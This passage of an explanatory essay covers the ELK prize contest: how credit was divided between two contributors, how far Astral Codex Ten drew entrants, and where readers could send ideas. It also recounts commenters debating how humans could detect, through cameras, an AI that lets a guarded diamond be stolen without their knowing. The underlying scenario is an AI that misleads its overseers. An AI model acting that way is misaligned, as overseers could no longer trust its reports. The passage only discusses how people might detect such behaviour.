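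In the same discussion, Dalrymple estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. Suppose Dalrymple alone had a 50% chance of the idea, Viteri's comment alone had none, and the two together were certain to produce it. Averaging over the two possible orders of contribution then gives Viteri 25% of the credit, so Dalrymple suggested giving him $1,250 of the $5,000 prize Dalrymple had won. An entrant could have estimated the blog's influence in the same way, by asking how likely they would have been to enter without seeing its notice. Without such estimates, even a list of entrants who read Astral Codex Ten wouldn't show how many entered because of the blog.

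The closest thing to a link is a comment under Alexander's July post, in which a reader mentions submitting a few ideas to the contest and not winning. So at least one entrant read the blog by July, but this reader doesn't say that they entered because of the notice.

The announcement reached so many technically minded people that it probably drew some entries, and my best estimate is a handful.

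### What readers could still do in July

At the end of his July post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander told readers they could still post their ideas on the AI Alignment Forum "and expect good responses", or consider applying to work at ARC.

Alexander's first suggestion was harder to follow than he made it sound. Commenters pointed out that the Alignment Forum let only established researchers post directly. One had considered reposting a comment there but decided against it after reading the rules. Others explained that newcomers could post on LessWrong instead, where the same researchers would probably see their work and moderators could promote it to the Alignment Forum. Alexander would have served outsiders better by including this advice in his post.

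Some readers who had just read about ELK played a complete round of builder and breaker in the comments, although Alexander hadn't explained the game to them. One proposed training a second AI to remove the diamond in as few steps as possible after the first had finished guarding it. If the second AI did nothing, people would know that the diamond was already gone. Another reader asked how anyone would train the second AI, since people would have to judge its success through the same cameras. The first reader conceded that this would take an expensive check of what had really happened, and a third replied that such a check would leave no problem to solve.

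Readers with a promising strategy could also email it to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after the deadline, though Alexander didn't mention this. ARC had invited such proposals in a footnote to its first-round results and said it might still consider them for a prize. A job at ARC was much less likely than a prize, since according to Karnofsky the organization consisted of Christiano and Xu when the contest began.
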